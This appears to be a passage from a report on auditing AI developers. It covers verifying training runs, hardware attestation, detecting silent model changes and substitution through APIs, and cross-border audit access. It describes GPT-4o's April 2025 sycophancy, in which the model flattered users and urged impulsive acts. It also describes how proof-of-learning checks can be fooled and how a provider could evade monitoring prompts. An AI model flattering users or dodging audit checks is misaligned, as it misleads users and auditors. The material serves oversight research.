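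Shavit's design tries to close these gaps by having the chips keep records. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would hash whatever part of the model was in the chip's memory and store the result. The company would keep a transcript of each training run, containing the data in order, the settings and regular checkpoints. Inspectors would then pick chips at random, read the stored hashes and ask the company for the matching transcripts. If it couldn't produce one, or a transcript showed a run above the permitted size, the inspectors would have found a violation.

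This would take surprisingly few inspections. Suppose the limit is 1.27 × 10^26 operations. At top speed, a run of that size takes 1.47 million chip-days, so if the company spreads it over a year it occupies about 4% of a 100,000-chip fleet. Shavit assumes that each chip stores a hash about every ten days, so about 95% of the chips involved would hold a trace within a month. A randomly chosen chip would then have about a 3.8% chance of holding one, and the chance of finding at least one trace in 60 inspections is:

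1 − (1 − 0.038)^60 ≈ 0.90

For a limit just under the EU's 10^25 threshold, inspectors would need to examine about 771 chips a year. This figure applies to runs that reach at least twice the limit, because a hash stored before a run passes the limit doesn't prove a violation.

Shavit presented a design but did no experiments. The design assumes that inspectors know about every chip, would notice physical tampering, and can tell a real transcript from a fake one. Shavit left the problem of detecting fake transcripts open. Companies had also already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many of which lacked the security features the design requires.

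Later proposals would record more. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a secure processor would issue a receipt for every job, and the receipts would have to add up to the data centre's full capacity. This would largely automate compute accounting. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic in and out of a computing cluster with a device that both sides trust. The design is only schematic and isn't meant to detect undeclared sites.

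### Re-running parts of the training

The most direct way to test a transcript is to repeat the training it describes and check whether that produces the same model. Repeating the whole run in the example above would cost another $139 million, so researchers have looked for ways to repeat only parts of it.

In 2021 researchers proposed a method called proof-of-learning. The auditor starts from one saved checkpoint, trains the model on the next batch of data exactly as the transcript describes, and compares the result with the company's next checkpoint. Tiny differences in how chips calculate mean that the two never match perfectly, so the auditor measures how far apart they are:

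error = distance between the auditor's checkpoint and the company's ÷ average distance the two moved from the starting checkpoint

If the error is small enough, the segment passes. Other researchers soon found ways to fool the original scheme. Nicolas Papernot, one of its inventors, co-wrote a 2023 paper, "Proof-of-learning is currently more broken than you think", which *OVIG* (2026) cites.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added a test that takes less computation and that an auditor can apply to every segment. A language model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. The auditor samples a little text from each segment and measures how much better the model predicts it than text kept out of training. This advantage should jump at the checkpoint straight after the segment, but there is no jump if the company invented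 the checkpoint.

They also use a hash of the dataset to set the model's random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one document changes the whole order, which makes it much harder to forge a transcript that ends in the real model.

Choi and colleagues tested this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and on published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models with up to a billion weights. Their tests caught transcripts that joined two different runs, transcripts with invented checkpoints, and runs that skipped as little as 5% of the declared data in a segment. The new tests used 1% of the data and needed 1.3% as much computing as the training, not counting any re-running. The same share of computing for the 10^26 run would cost about $1.8 million.

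Undeclared extra data is harder to find, because the auditor doesn't know what text to test for. Re-running a segment of training revealed it even when only 5% of the data came from a different source. But the auditor has to choose the right segments to re-run, and Choi and colleagues say their method would miss modest additions to a few segments. An auditor therefore can't yet use it to establish whether a company trained on a particular copyrighted book, or whether someone planted a hidden weakness using a handful of examples.

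The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because the data doesn't exist before training starts. This is a serious gap for auditing current frontier models. The main GPT-2 experiment used roughly 6.5 × 10^18 operations by the usual rule of thumb, and a 10^26-operation run would be about 15 million times larger.

A newer method, *PoTS* (2025), has the auditor repeat training steps during the run, so the auditor can find problems before the model is finished. It also has the auditor repeat its own runs to learn how much variation is normal.

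*zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The company commits to a fixed set of weights before the auditor chooses the test text, so it can't adjust the model to pass. For a model with 13 billion weights, it took 131 seconds to produce the proof for the parts of the model it covers. But the proof is only about how the finished weights perform, so it can't establish how the company trained the model.

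Nobody appears to have published an independent re-run of even part of a frontier training run. A partial re-run would be a good pilot for a developer and an auditor, since they could do it on the developer's own chips without new hardware.

### What secure hardware can prove

Hardware attestation, unlike the attestation that accountants and certifiers provide, comes from a chip. The chip calculates a hash of the software it loads at startup and signs the hash with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer. An outsider can check the signature to confirm that a genuine chip started that program. The secure enclaves that AISI and OpenMined have tried for model testing rely on the same technique.

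If Company A used this for training and gave the auditor detailed logs of its code and data, the signatures would be evidence that the code ran as claimed, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). They wouldn't be evidence that the code was safe, or that the company wasn't running something else on other chips.

The size of training runs has been a major obstacle. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still described the lack of support for several AI chips working together as the central limitation. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described a system that protects several chips and encrypts the links between them. This is progress, but a run on 100,000 chips would need the same protection across thousands of servers.

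Some researchers avoid the problem by using secure hardware only for spot checks. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), ordinary chips do the heavy calculations, and a small secure processor repeats a random selection of them. AFTUNE, the system in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), records hashes while a company fine-tunes a model for a customer. The customer can later choose a stretch of the training and have secure hardware recalculate it. An auditor could use either approach much as a financial auditor tests selected transactions.

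Attestation requires trusting the chip's manufacturer and whoever controls the building. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that the cloud provider has to guard the hardware against physical attack, but in an audit, the company under examination may own the building. In 2025 Nvidia did not claim that its version could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Baker and colleagues note that individual researchers with small budgets have broken leading companies' hardware security, and that fixing a flaw in the chips could mean replacing millions of them. Attestation is therefore better evidence when the auditor can also inspect the machines.

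### Checking data without reading all of it

An auditor can check some claims about training data without seeing most of it. The auditor could run the memorisation test on a 1% sample to confirm that Company A used the dataset it named. Choi and colleagues suggest arranging the hashes in a tree, so that the company can prove that selected documents belong to the dataset without revealing the rest.

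A sample is much less useful for showing that a dataset contains nothing forbidden. If an auditor reads 10,000 randomly chosen documents and finds no private medical records, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 documents in the dataset contain them. In a dataset of 10 billion documents, nearly 3 million could still contain them.

To rule that out, a person or a program has to search the whole dataset. Shavit proposes using a small computing cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connections. The company first gives the auditor hashes of the data and later loads the data onto the cluster. A program checks that the data matches the hashes, searches it for forbidden material and reports only whether the dataset passed. The auditor never sees the documents, though the search will find only what its designers specified.

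*PAL\*M* (2026) aims for a similar result on the company's own machines, using hashes and secure hardware together to attest to properties of a dataset. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs to tie a fine-tuned model to declared data sources. Both could reduce how much a company has to reveal, which matters because developers may be reluctant to share training transcripts for commercial reasons (*Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, 2023).

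None of these methods can establish that the company had the right to use the data, because a hash of a stolen book looks no different from a hash of a licensed one. To establish that right, the auditor needs licences, records of how the company collected the data, and invoices from suppliers, and must match them to the files used in training.

### Using people as well as machines

Since each technical method has gaps, Baker and colleagues recommend six largely independent layers of checks. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and outside sensors combined with re-running. The others are whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Ideally, each layer should catch a violation even if the others fail.

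Their report draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, but does not test the layers. It covers only work that uses thousands of chips for months. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around the technical layers until much more research and development is done. The 2026 power studies have since begun to test the sensor layer, but nobody has yet shown that all the layers work together in a real data centre.

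The layers that rely on people need much less new technology, and a private auditor could use some of them now. An auditor could question the engineers who scheduled the jobs and give staff a confidential way to report an undisclosed run. Scher suggests asking at least five employees from different divisions to sign a statement that no forbidden work is under way. A company would then need more people to lie to hide such work, though the method still depends on choosing employees who would know about it.

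Scher also suggests placing full-time auditors inside companies, as the US nuclear regulator has done at every nuclear power plant since 1978. These auditors could notice a new project or an unusual demand for chips that a yearly visit would miss. But Scher expects AI systems to do a growing share of AI research. If so, fewer employees may know about any given training run, and auditors will have to rely more on logs and power readings, which are still hard to trust.

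## How long does an audit finding hold once the system changes?

An auditor may establish how a company trained a model and how safely the model behaves, but the company can change the product the next day without changing its name. Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

### What can change under the same name

A developer can change a model's weights after an audit. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT during the model's first year. Each involved further training, so a finding that one version refused dangerous requests might not hold for the next.

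A company can also rewrite the system prompt. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, telling the model to keep its answers short. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of testing had shown no problem, but when the company later ran a broader set of tests, scores on one of them fell by 3%. Anthropic removed the line after four days. An earlier finding about the quality of the code the tool wrote would have been out of date for those four days.

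Loosening a filter can invalidate a finding that the product blocks dangerous requests, and adding one can invalidate a finding about accuracy. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 as Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* describes a safeguard that could degrade answers to some questions about AI development without clearly telling users. Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible.

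Giving a model new tools can make an existing weakness more dangerous. An auditor might accept that a model sometimes misreads instructions if it can only draft emails, but not if it can also send them.

A provider can route requests to a different model while customers keep using the old model's name. When DeepSeek retired its V4 Flash model in September 2026, it temporarily sent requests for the old name to V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek announced this, but a customer who missed the announcement could easily have relied on an audit of V4 Flash while using V4.1 Flash.

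Memory can change a model's behaviour for one user and not another, so test results from new accounts may not apply to people who have used the product for months. Customers can also fine-tune a model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) found that fine-tuning a Llama model on computer code also changed how it continued Wikipedia articles. An audit of the standard model therefore doesn't cover a customer's fine-tuned version, even if the customer's training data had nothing to do with safety.

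A server fault can change how a system behaves even if nobody means to change anything. In August 2025 a routing bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that this affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, but never more than 0.18% of those on Amazon's service. An auditor who tested Claude through Amazon would probably have missed the bug.

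### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

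Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations, which cover areas such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch covered mostly harm by malicious users, so they were poorly suited to catching flattery. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour explicitly discourage it.

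The best warning came from expert testers who talked to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they had not been specifically looking for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the test results were good, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that GPT-4o was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Users therefore had three different configurations of GPT-4o in less than a week.

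An auditor who approved GPT-4o in early April could have been right about that version, but ChatGPT users had a different one for several days in late April. A rule requiring a new audit for each new model might not have triggered one, because the name stayed the same. OpenAI also expected the update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it proactively, so an auditor who waited for the company to report important changes might have learned about this one from public complaints.

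### Testing whether the deployed model is the audited one

The most exact check is to compare a hash of the weights recorded during the audit with a later hash of the file on the company's servers. The auditor can do the same for the system prompt, filter settings and routing rules. Any difference shows that a file has changed, but not whether the change matters.

The auditor also needs evidence that the company is using the hashed file to answer customers. Hardware attestation could supply some of it. A cryptographic proof for each answer would be stronger, but these proofs are still slow to produce for large models. One such system takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). All these methods need the company's cooperation.

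An auditor can compare outputs without that cooperation. Two samples from the same model will differ because the model chooses its words partly at random, so the auditor has to test whether they differ by more than chance. Gao and colleagues sent the same prompts to a reference copy of a model and to a commercial service. They then counted how often pairs of answers had the same character in the same position:

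distance = average matches within the reference sample + average matches within the service's sample − 2 × average matches between the samples

Suppose two reference answers match in 12 positions on average, two of the service's answers also match in 12, and a reference answer and a service answer match in only 9. The distance is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both samples came from the same model, the distance would be close to zero. The auditor can compare samples that both come from the reference copy to find out how large a distance chance could produce.

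In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, the addresses through which companies offer a model to other software, serving four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven endpoints gave outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than $1. One author, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, a provider that passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and says the company did not see the results before publication.

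A difference doesn't prove cheating or harm, since providers often store weights with less numerical precision to save money, which may barely affect the answers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the same test on unofficial resellers of AI models, warns against treating a pass as a certificate that the provider is serving the right model.

Newer tests are much cheaper. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible first tokens. They found 37 suspected changes over more than four months. Two of the providers they contacted declined to give details and two others did not reply, so most of the changes remain unexplained. The method works only if the provider reveals these probabilities. On OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, 23% of the reachable endpoints did.

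*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes from the output text alone. The method uses prompts for which two words are almost equally likely to begin the answer, because even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie. The monitor sends five such prompts three times each. If an unchanged model picks each of the tied words half the time, its three answers to any one prompt will match a quarter of the time, but this will happen for all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks. So if a model that used to alternate now gives the same word every time for each prompt, it has probably changed. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, the method found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI that it had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one.

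A provider that swaps models on only some requests is harder to catch. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) was an early attempt to detect this. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for settings that honest providers often vary, then counts the answers that the claimed model would still be very unlikely to give. With 200 requests, its detection rate for a provider swapping 10% of answers was at least 69% in 13 of 16 set-ups. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. Adapted versions of the two older tests caught none of the 10% swaps in the main comparison. But in one set-up *API-TAIL* also caught none, even with 400 requests.

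*API-TAIL* requires a copy of the claimed model, so an outsider can use it for models with public weights but not for Claude or GPT. *KBF* (2026) instead compares a reseller with the developer's official service. It detected all 155 substitutions it was meant to catch, with no false alarms in 16 control tests. The comparison can expose a dishonest reseller, but it can't show that the official service still matches the version an auditor examined. To check that later, the auditor should save reference outputs during the audit.

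Output tests can also miss changes. The letter "x" would not trigger a filter for bioweapons questions, so the answers would look the same if the company turned that filter off. The auditor therefore has to include some prompts that the filter should block. Tests of the programming interface can also miss changes to an app. For example, the Claude Code problems of spring 2026 did not affect Anthropic's programming interface. A provider could also recognise the monitoring prompts and send them to the original model, so the auditor should vary them and make them look like ordinary requests.

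### Matching the checks to the speed of change

Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company as often as it tends to change. Auditors would examine slow-moving things such as governance, safety culture and security once or twice a year. Training runs, releases and serious incidents would trigger a review. Software would continuously monitor the live service's behaviour, settings and patterns of use.

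Existing practice partly covers this. AIUC-1 has quarterly retests, and METR reviews successive risk reports after the company publishes them. Neither would reliably catch a change as short as the line in Claude Code's prompt, which lasted only four days.

Brundage and colleagues also want certificates to list the conditions they depend on. If one of those conditions changed materially, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until someone reviewed it. Similarly, an aviation company that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements must apply to amend its approval. But AI products change much more often than most regulated products, and there is no agreement yet on how large a change should count as material.

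Developers will probably want a high threshold, since every review takes time and may delay an update. The GPT-4o case suggests that they should not set the threshold alone. It would be safer for developers to log every change and for the auditor to decide which ones need new tests.

### A finding with conditions attached

An auditor's finding about an invented product might read:

> Between 2 and 20 November 2026, we sent 2,000 requests for help with cyberattacks to Model 4 through Company A's public app. The system blocked 1,990. This finding applies only under the conditions listed below and expires on 20 May 2027.

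| Condition | Change that would suspend the finding | How the auditor would find out |
|---|---|---|
| The weights match the recorded hash | Further training | Hash comparison; output tests |
| System prompt 12 and filter 8 are in use | Any edit to either | Change log; repeated test requests |
| Web search is the only tool | Permission to run code | Change log; inspection of the live settings |
| Model 4 answers every request | Routing to a cheaper model at busy times | Routing records; output tests |
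| Memory is off, and no customer has fine-tuned the model | A memory feature, or a customer's own version | Product settings; list of customer versions |

Suppose Company A lets Model 4 run code on 10 December. The weights and filters stay the same, and the system may still block 99.5% of the requests. But the finding no longer holds, because the model can now carry out parts of an attack that it could previously only describe. The auditor needs to design new tests, not just repeat the old ones.

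If Company A had only corrected a spelling mistake in the system prompt, the auditor could reasonably resend 200 of the original requests and restore the finding if no more than two got through. If the share of requests getting through had risen from 0.5% to 5%, a serious problem, this quick check would catch it more than 99% of the time. But if the share had doubled to 1%, the check would catch it only about a third of the time.

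### Is continuous monitoring too expensive or intrusive?

Detecting a change is cheap. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, checking one endpoint every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 with the probability method, $2.20 with the text-only method, and $332 with standard benchmark questions. One earlier project ran benchmarks on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

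Working out what a change means costs much more than detecting it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found an average of 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, a company with 20 endpoints would produce about 17 alerts a year. Running a full audit for each one, at $300,000 or more, would be too expensive, but the auditor could resolve most alerts by checking the change log and running a short set of tests. Cost is therefore a poor argument against monitoring, even though it is a good reason not to repeat the whole audit after every change.

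A cheap monitor also can't show an auditor which problems to look for. It could have detected that GPT-4o had changed, but not that the new version was sycophantic. Someone would still have needed to test for sycophancy or take the expert testers' doubts seriously.

How strong the privacy objection is depends on what the auditor monitors. Output tests use the auditor's own prompts, while hashes and change logs needn't contain customers' messages. Monitoring how people use the product is more intrusive, because their conversations may include medical details or business secrets. But those conversations can also reveal problems that tests miss. In 2025 Anthropic found that its evaluations had not captured the poor answers users were reporting. Its privacy controls also made the bugs behind them harder to diagnose, because they limited engineers' access to conversations.

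An auditor can often avoid reading conversations by having the company run an agreed search on its own servers and report only totals, such as how many messages each filter blocked on each route. The auditor would need to check the search program and plant test messages to confirm that it counts them. If the totals look wrong, the auditor could read a small sample under strict confidentiality rules, starting with conversations users had chosen to submit as feedback.

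Auditors may also need to keep their tests secret. Some independent testers withheld their private test questions from Claude Fable 5 because users had to let Anthropic keep their prompts for 30 days, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. A contract for continuous monitoring should therefore bar the company from training models on the auditor's prompts and require it to delete the prompts by a set date.

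## What happens to an audit when the work crosses borders?

An auditor can hash a file or send test requests the same way in any country. But the right to enter a data centre, question staff or take a log out of the country depends on contracts and local law, so it can change at each border.

### One system in five countries

Suppose Company A trains a model in the United States and pays a contractor in India to fine-tune it on conversations about banking. Company A then runs copies of the fine-tuned model in data centres in Ireland and Singapore. A German bank uses the system to answer customers' questions about their accounts, and hires a German accounting firm to check that every answer comes from the version Company A safety-tested, with its filters on.

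| Part of the system | Evidence kept there | Auditor with the easiest access | Authority with some power over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, United States | Training logs, checkpoints, test results | A technical evaluator or accounting firm that Company A admits | Federal Trade Commission |
| Fine-tuning, India | Training examples, instructions to staff, job logs | An Indian firm, if the contractor agrees | Data Protection Board, for personal data; CERT-In, for cyber incidents |
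| Hosting, Ireland | Files in use, server settings, access logs | An Irish firm using the bank's contractual audit right | Data Protection Commission |
| Hosting, Singapore | The same, plus records of when it takes over from Ireland | A Singapore firm, if the audit right extends there | Personal Data Protection Commission |
| Use, Germany | System prompt, connected databases, complaints | The bank's own auditor | BaFin, the financial regulator; the European Central Bank for the largest banks |

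No authority in the table can demand all of this evidence, although the EU AI Act applies to American developers that sell models in Europe.

The German firm's most useful tool is the bank's contract with Company A. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to have the right to inspect and audit technology suppliers that support critical or important functions. The bank can appoint an outside auditor to do this. But if the bank decided that a customer chatbot wasn't an important function, it may never have asked for the right. Even a well-drafted contract may not cover a contractor in India that did its work before the bank became a customer.

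Auditors also have to compare the sites with each other. Suppose servers in Ireland normally handle the bank's requests and servers in Singapore take over during outages. An engineer updates the filter in Ireland but forgets to update it in Singapore. The German firm could send thousands of test requests from Frankfurt and an Irish firm could inspect the Irish servers, and both would correctly report that the filter works. To find the fault, someone has to read the routing rules, see that Singapore is the backup, and compare the filters at the two sites.

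### A global firm made of national firms

Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC each have people in all five countries, but each is a network of legally separate national firms that share a name and methods. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States, inspects the national firms individually. It lists four separate inspection reports dated 24 July 2025 for KPMG's Indian firm, EY's Canadian firm, and Deloitte's Swedish and Japanese firms.

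A German member firm of an audit network can't simply order its Indian counterpart to investigate something. In financial audits, ISA 600, the IAASB's standard for group audits, sets out how a lead auditor relies on other auditors. The lead auditor first works out which parts of the group are most likely to contain serious errors. It checks that the local auditors are competent and independent, then tells them what to test and how large an error they must report. It supervises them, reviews their work more closely where the risk is higher, and decides whether the evidence is sufficient. If a legal restriction keeps it from essential evidence and it has no alternative, it can't give a clean opinion.

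The lead auditor alone is responsible for the opinion, and its report normally doesn't mention the other firms. American rules also let a lead auditor state that another firm audited part of the accounts and took responsibility for that part. In AI audits, naming the firm that did each part would probably help readers more, because they could see, for example, that nobody visited Singapore.

ISA 600 covers financial statements, so a firm checking a claim about AI would more likely use ISAE 3000, which has much briefer rules on relying on another practitioner. The firm could still borrow ISA 600's method. The German firm might tell the Singapore firm to arrive without notice, pick three servers that can answer the bank's customers, and hash the weights and filter settings on each. This instruction is much better than asking whether controls in Singapore are adequate, because the lead auditor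 can compare the hashes with those from Ireland.

The Singapore firm may not have anyone who can do this. Where one organisation lacks the skills, Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or a consortium of auditors. Either arrangement could bring in a technical evaluator, but it would also give the lead auditor another firm to supervise.

Supervision can fail even in ordinary financial audits. In December 2025 the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, sanctioned an American firm for violations that included failing to reasonably supervise an unregistered accounting firm in China (*All Updates and News Releases*). Auditors of AI would face the same temptation to accept a distant colleague's summary, and they have less experience of what a good summary should contain.

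### Laws that stop evidence at the border

Even a willing local auditor may not be allowed to send the evidence to Germany or receive it from there. Under EU data protection law, sending personal data from Ireland to Singapore requires a legal safeguard, usually a standard contract and an assessment of the destination's laws. European regulators also treat remote viewing as a transfer, so the same requirement applies when a specialist in Singapore reads Irish chat logs on a screen. These rules rarely make an audit impossible, but they can delay it until the system being audited has changed.

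Professional secrecy also limits what an auditor can share. A German auditor who discloses a client's secrets without authority may be committing a crime, so the bank has to give permission before its auditor shows the Indian firm anything confidential, such as transcripts of failed conversations.

American export controls can apply even if no file leaves the country. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. A German auditor in California may therefore need a licence to read a document about advanced chips that an American colleague can read without one. US permanent residents are exempt.

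Export rules for model weights have been less stable. In January 2025 the US government put the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations under export control. That May, two days before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the rule. Before examining a model from abroad, an auditor has to check how the law currently classifies each kind of file.

State security laws can block access altogether. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without government approval. If Company A moved its Asian hosting from Singapore to Shanghai, the German firm might still get a local auditor's report, but it could not promise BaFin the underlying logs.

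A developer could refuse an auditor from a rival country on security grounds. Hurel and colleagues include exploitation by state-sponsored actors among the risks of giving evaluators access. They also describe how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation was refocused on national security in 2025. Its tasks now include looking for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems. A Chinese developer is unlikely to give such a body the confidential access it might give a commercial auditor.

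Auditors can avoid many of these barriers by analysing the evidence where it is and sending only the result, such as a hash of the filter settings or the totals from an agreed search of the local logs. But the lead auditor then can't follow up an odd result by reading the underlying records, and so relies heavily on the local firm to notice that something looks wrong.

### Wirecard's missing money

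Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts, about a quarter of its balance sheet, probably didn't exist. Wirecard had claimed that partner companies, mostly in Asia and the Middle East, processed payments on its behalf, and that trustees kept the proceeds in Asian bank accounts. EY's German firm had approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade.

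An auditor can check a bank balance by asking the bank. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that EY, Wirecard's auditor, had not done this for three years with the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of Wirecard's money. EY had relied on documents and screenshots from a trustee and Wirecard. Wirecard later claimed that the money had moved to two banks in the Philippines. Both banks said that Wirecard wasn't a client and that documents saying otherwise were false.

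EY blamed an elaborate fraud by people in several countries who set out to deceive it. That helps explain why the papers looked convincing, but auditors ask banks for direct confirmation because a client's papers can be forged. Distance is also a poor excuse, since EY had member firms in Singapore and the Philippines. KPMG, which Wirecard's supervisory board had hired for a special investigation, reported in April 2020 that it could not verify the partner business.

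BaFin also missed the fraud. It supervised Wirecard's banking subsidiary but treated the parent as a technology company. A private panel was responsible for checking the parent's accounts first, and BaFin asked it to do so in February 2019. That month, BaFin also banned investors from betting against Wirecard's shares, and it later filed a criminal complaint against journalists who had reported on the company. BaFin couldn't inspect bank accounts in Singapore or Manila without help from authorities there. Germany has since given BaFin the power to examine companies' accounts directly, but it still needs help from foreign authorities to get evidence held abroad.

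An AI auditor could make much the same mistake by relying on Company A's dashboard, which might show the filters in Singapore switched on when they are off. The auditor should get the settings directly from the servers and ask the data-centre operator to confirm which servers Company A rents.

### American inspectors and Chinese audit files

In China, the law and the state obstructed American inspections of auditors. Many Chinese companies sell shares in the United States, and American law lets the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspect the firms that audit them. Inspectors need the auditors' working papers, which record the evidence examined and the conclusions drawn from it. China refused to provide them, citing national security, according to Compliance Week. It offered alternatives that the board's chairman at the time, William Duhnke, called "materially deficient".

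The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act changed the bargaining position. Companies would lose access to American stock exchanges if the board couldn't inspect their auditors for three years in a row, later shortened to two. About 200 China-based companies faced possible removal, Rappler (2023) reports. In August 2022 the United States and China signed an agreement that, "on paper", gave inspectors complete access to documents and staff at any firm they chose, according to Duhnke's successor, Erica Williams, quoted by the PCAOB.

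The board then tested the agreement. It sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks, and its inspection team was more than double the usual size. In its announcement that December, the PCAOB (2022) described three conditions that it said China had met:

- Inspectors chose the firms and audits themselves, without consulting or warning the Chinese authorities.
- They saw complete working papers with no redactions, and could keep the information they needed.
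- They could interview and take testimony from everyone involved in the audits.

PCAOB inspectors examined eight audits, four by KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and four by PwC in Hong Kong. Some were of large state-owned enterprises and companies in sensitive industries, which China had previously put off limits. The inspection reports, which the PCAOB (2023) released the following May, found serious deficiencies in all four KPMG Huazhen audits and three of the four by PwC. In each of these seven, inspectors believed that the firm hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its work, though the companies' accounts may still have been correct.

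The rate of seven in eight is alarming, but inspectors chose the audits partly because they looked risky, so it isn't an estimate for Chinese audits generally. Even if they had chosen at random, a sample of eight would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 47% to nearly 100%. The board said the findings were consistent with first inspections in other countries.

Deficiency rates also depend on the inspectors. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) examines a recent steep fall in the board's findings against the Big Four and puts the odds of it happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. Audits may have improved, but the board may also have changed how it inspects or how strict it wants to be. A low rate at a Chinese firm today would therefore be hard to compare with the results from 2022.

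American inspectors still have access four years later, though politicians in Washington doubt how good it is. The PCAOB has published reports, dated December 2025, on Da Hua, a mainland Chinese firm, and on BDO's Hong Kong firm. In February 2026 Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, told senators that the board's new members would evaluate whether access was "robust" (Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026)). *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) reports that the members were to look into suspicions that China may be gaming the agreement.

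A letter from the Office of Senator Rick Scott claims that the deal lets the Chinese government control access to auditors and withhold some types of information. This conflicts with the board's report that inspectors saw unredacted papers in 2022. The board's evidence is stronger for that year because it describes what inspectors actually received. But the senators could be right that the terms let China withhold information later.

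In October 2026 the board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China, the first such visit by a head of the board, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). He watched an inspection in Shanghai and met senior Chinese officials in Beijing. The American side repeated that it would not lower its standards and that cooperation depended on continued full access, as Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports. The visit is good evidence that inspections are continuing on the mainland as well as in Hong Kong, but a chairman watching one inspection can't tell whether every file is complete. Between September and mid-November, the PCAOB's *All Updates and News Releases* included no finding that China had obstructed access.

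The case is encouraging for inspecting AI across a political divide, including through the treaty-grade audits that AAL-4 describes. The United States got access by making it a condition of something Chinese companies wanted. But the talks took more than a decade, and the inspectors were reading papers from finished audits. Those papers still describe the same accounts a year later, whereas an AI company may change its model several times during a nine-week inspection. AI audits also have no equivalent set of papers in a common format that a foreign inspector could request.

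### Testing chips before they leave

The United States has also made private testing a condition of some exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. Before then, the bureau generally refused licences to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. Under the new rule, it considers each application separately if the exporter meets certain conditions, including having an independent laboratory review every shipment before it leaves.

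The laboratory confirms that the chip's processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity, and speed of connection to other chips are no higher than the application states. The rule covers chips with a performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The score is the number of operations a chip performs, in trillions a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is about 15,800.

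The rule avoids some difficulties of cross-border audits by keeping the work in one country. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test there, and have no stake in the deal beyond its fee. The exporter chooses the laboratory, but the bureau can disqualify any laboratory at any time for any reason.

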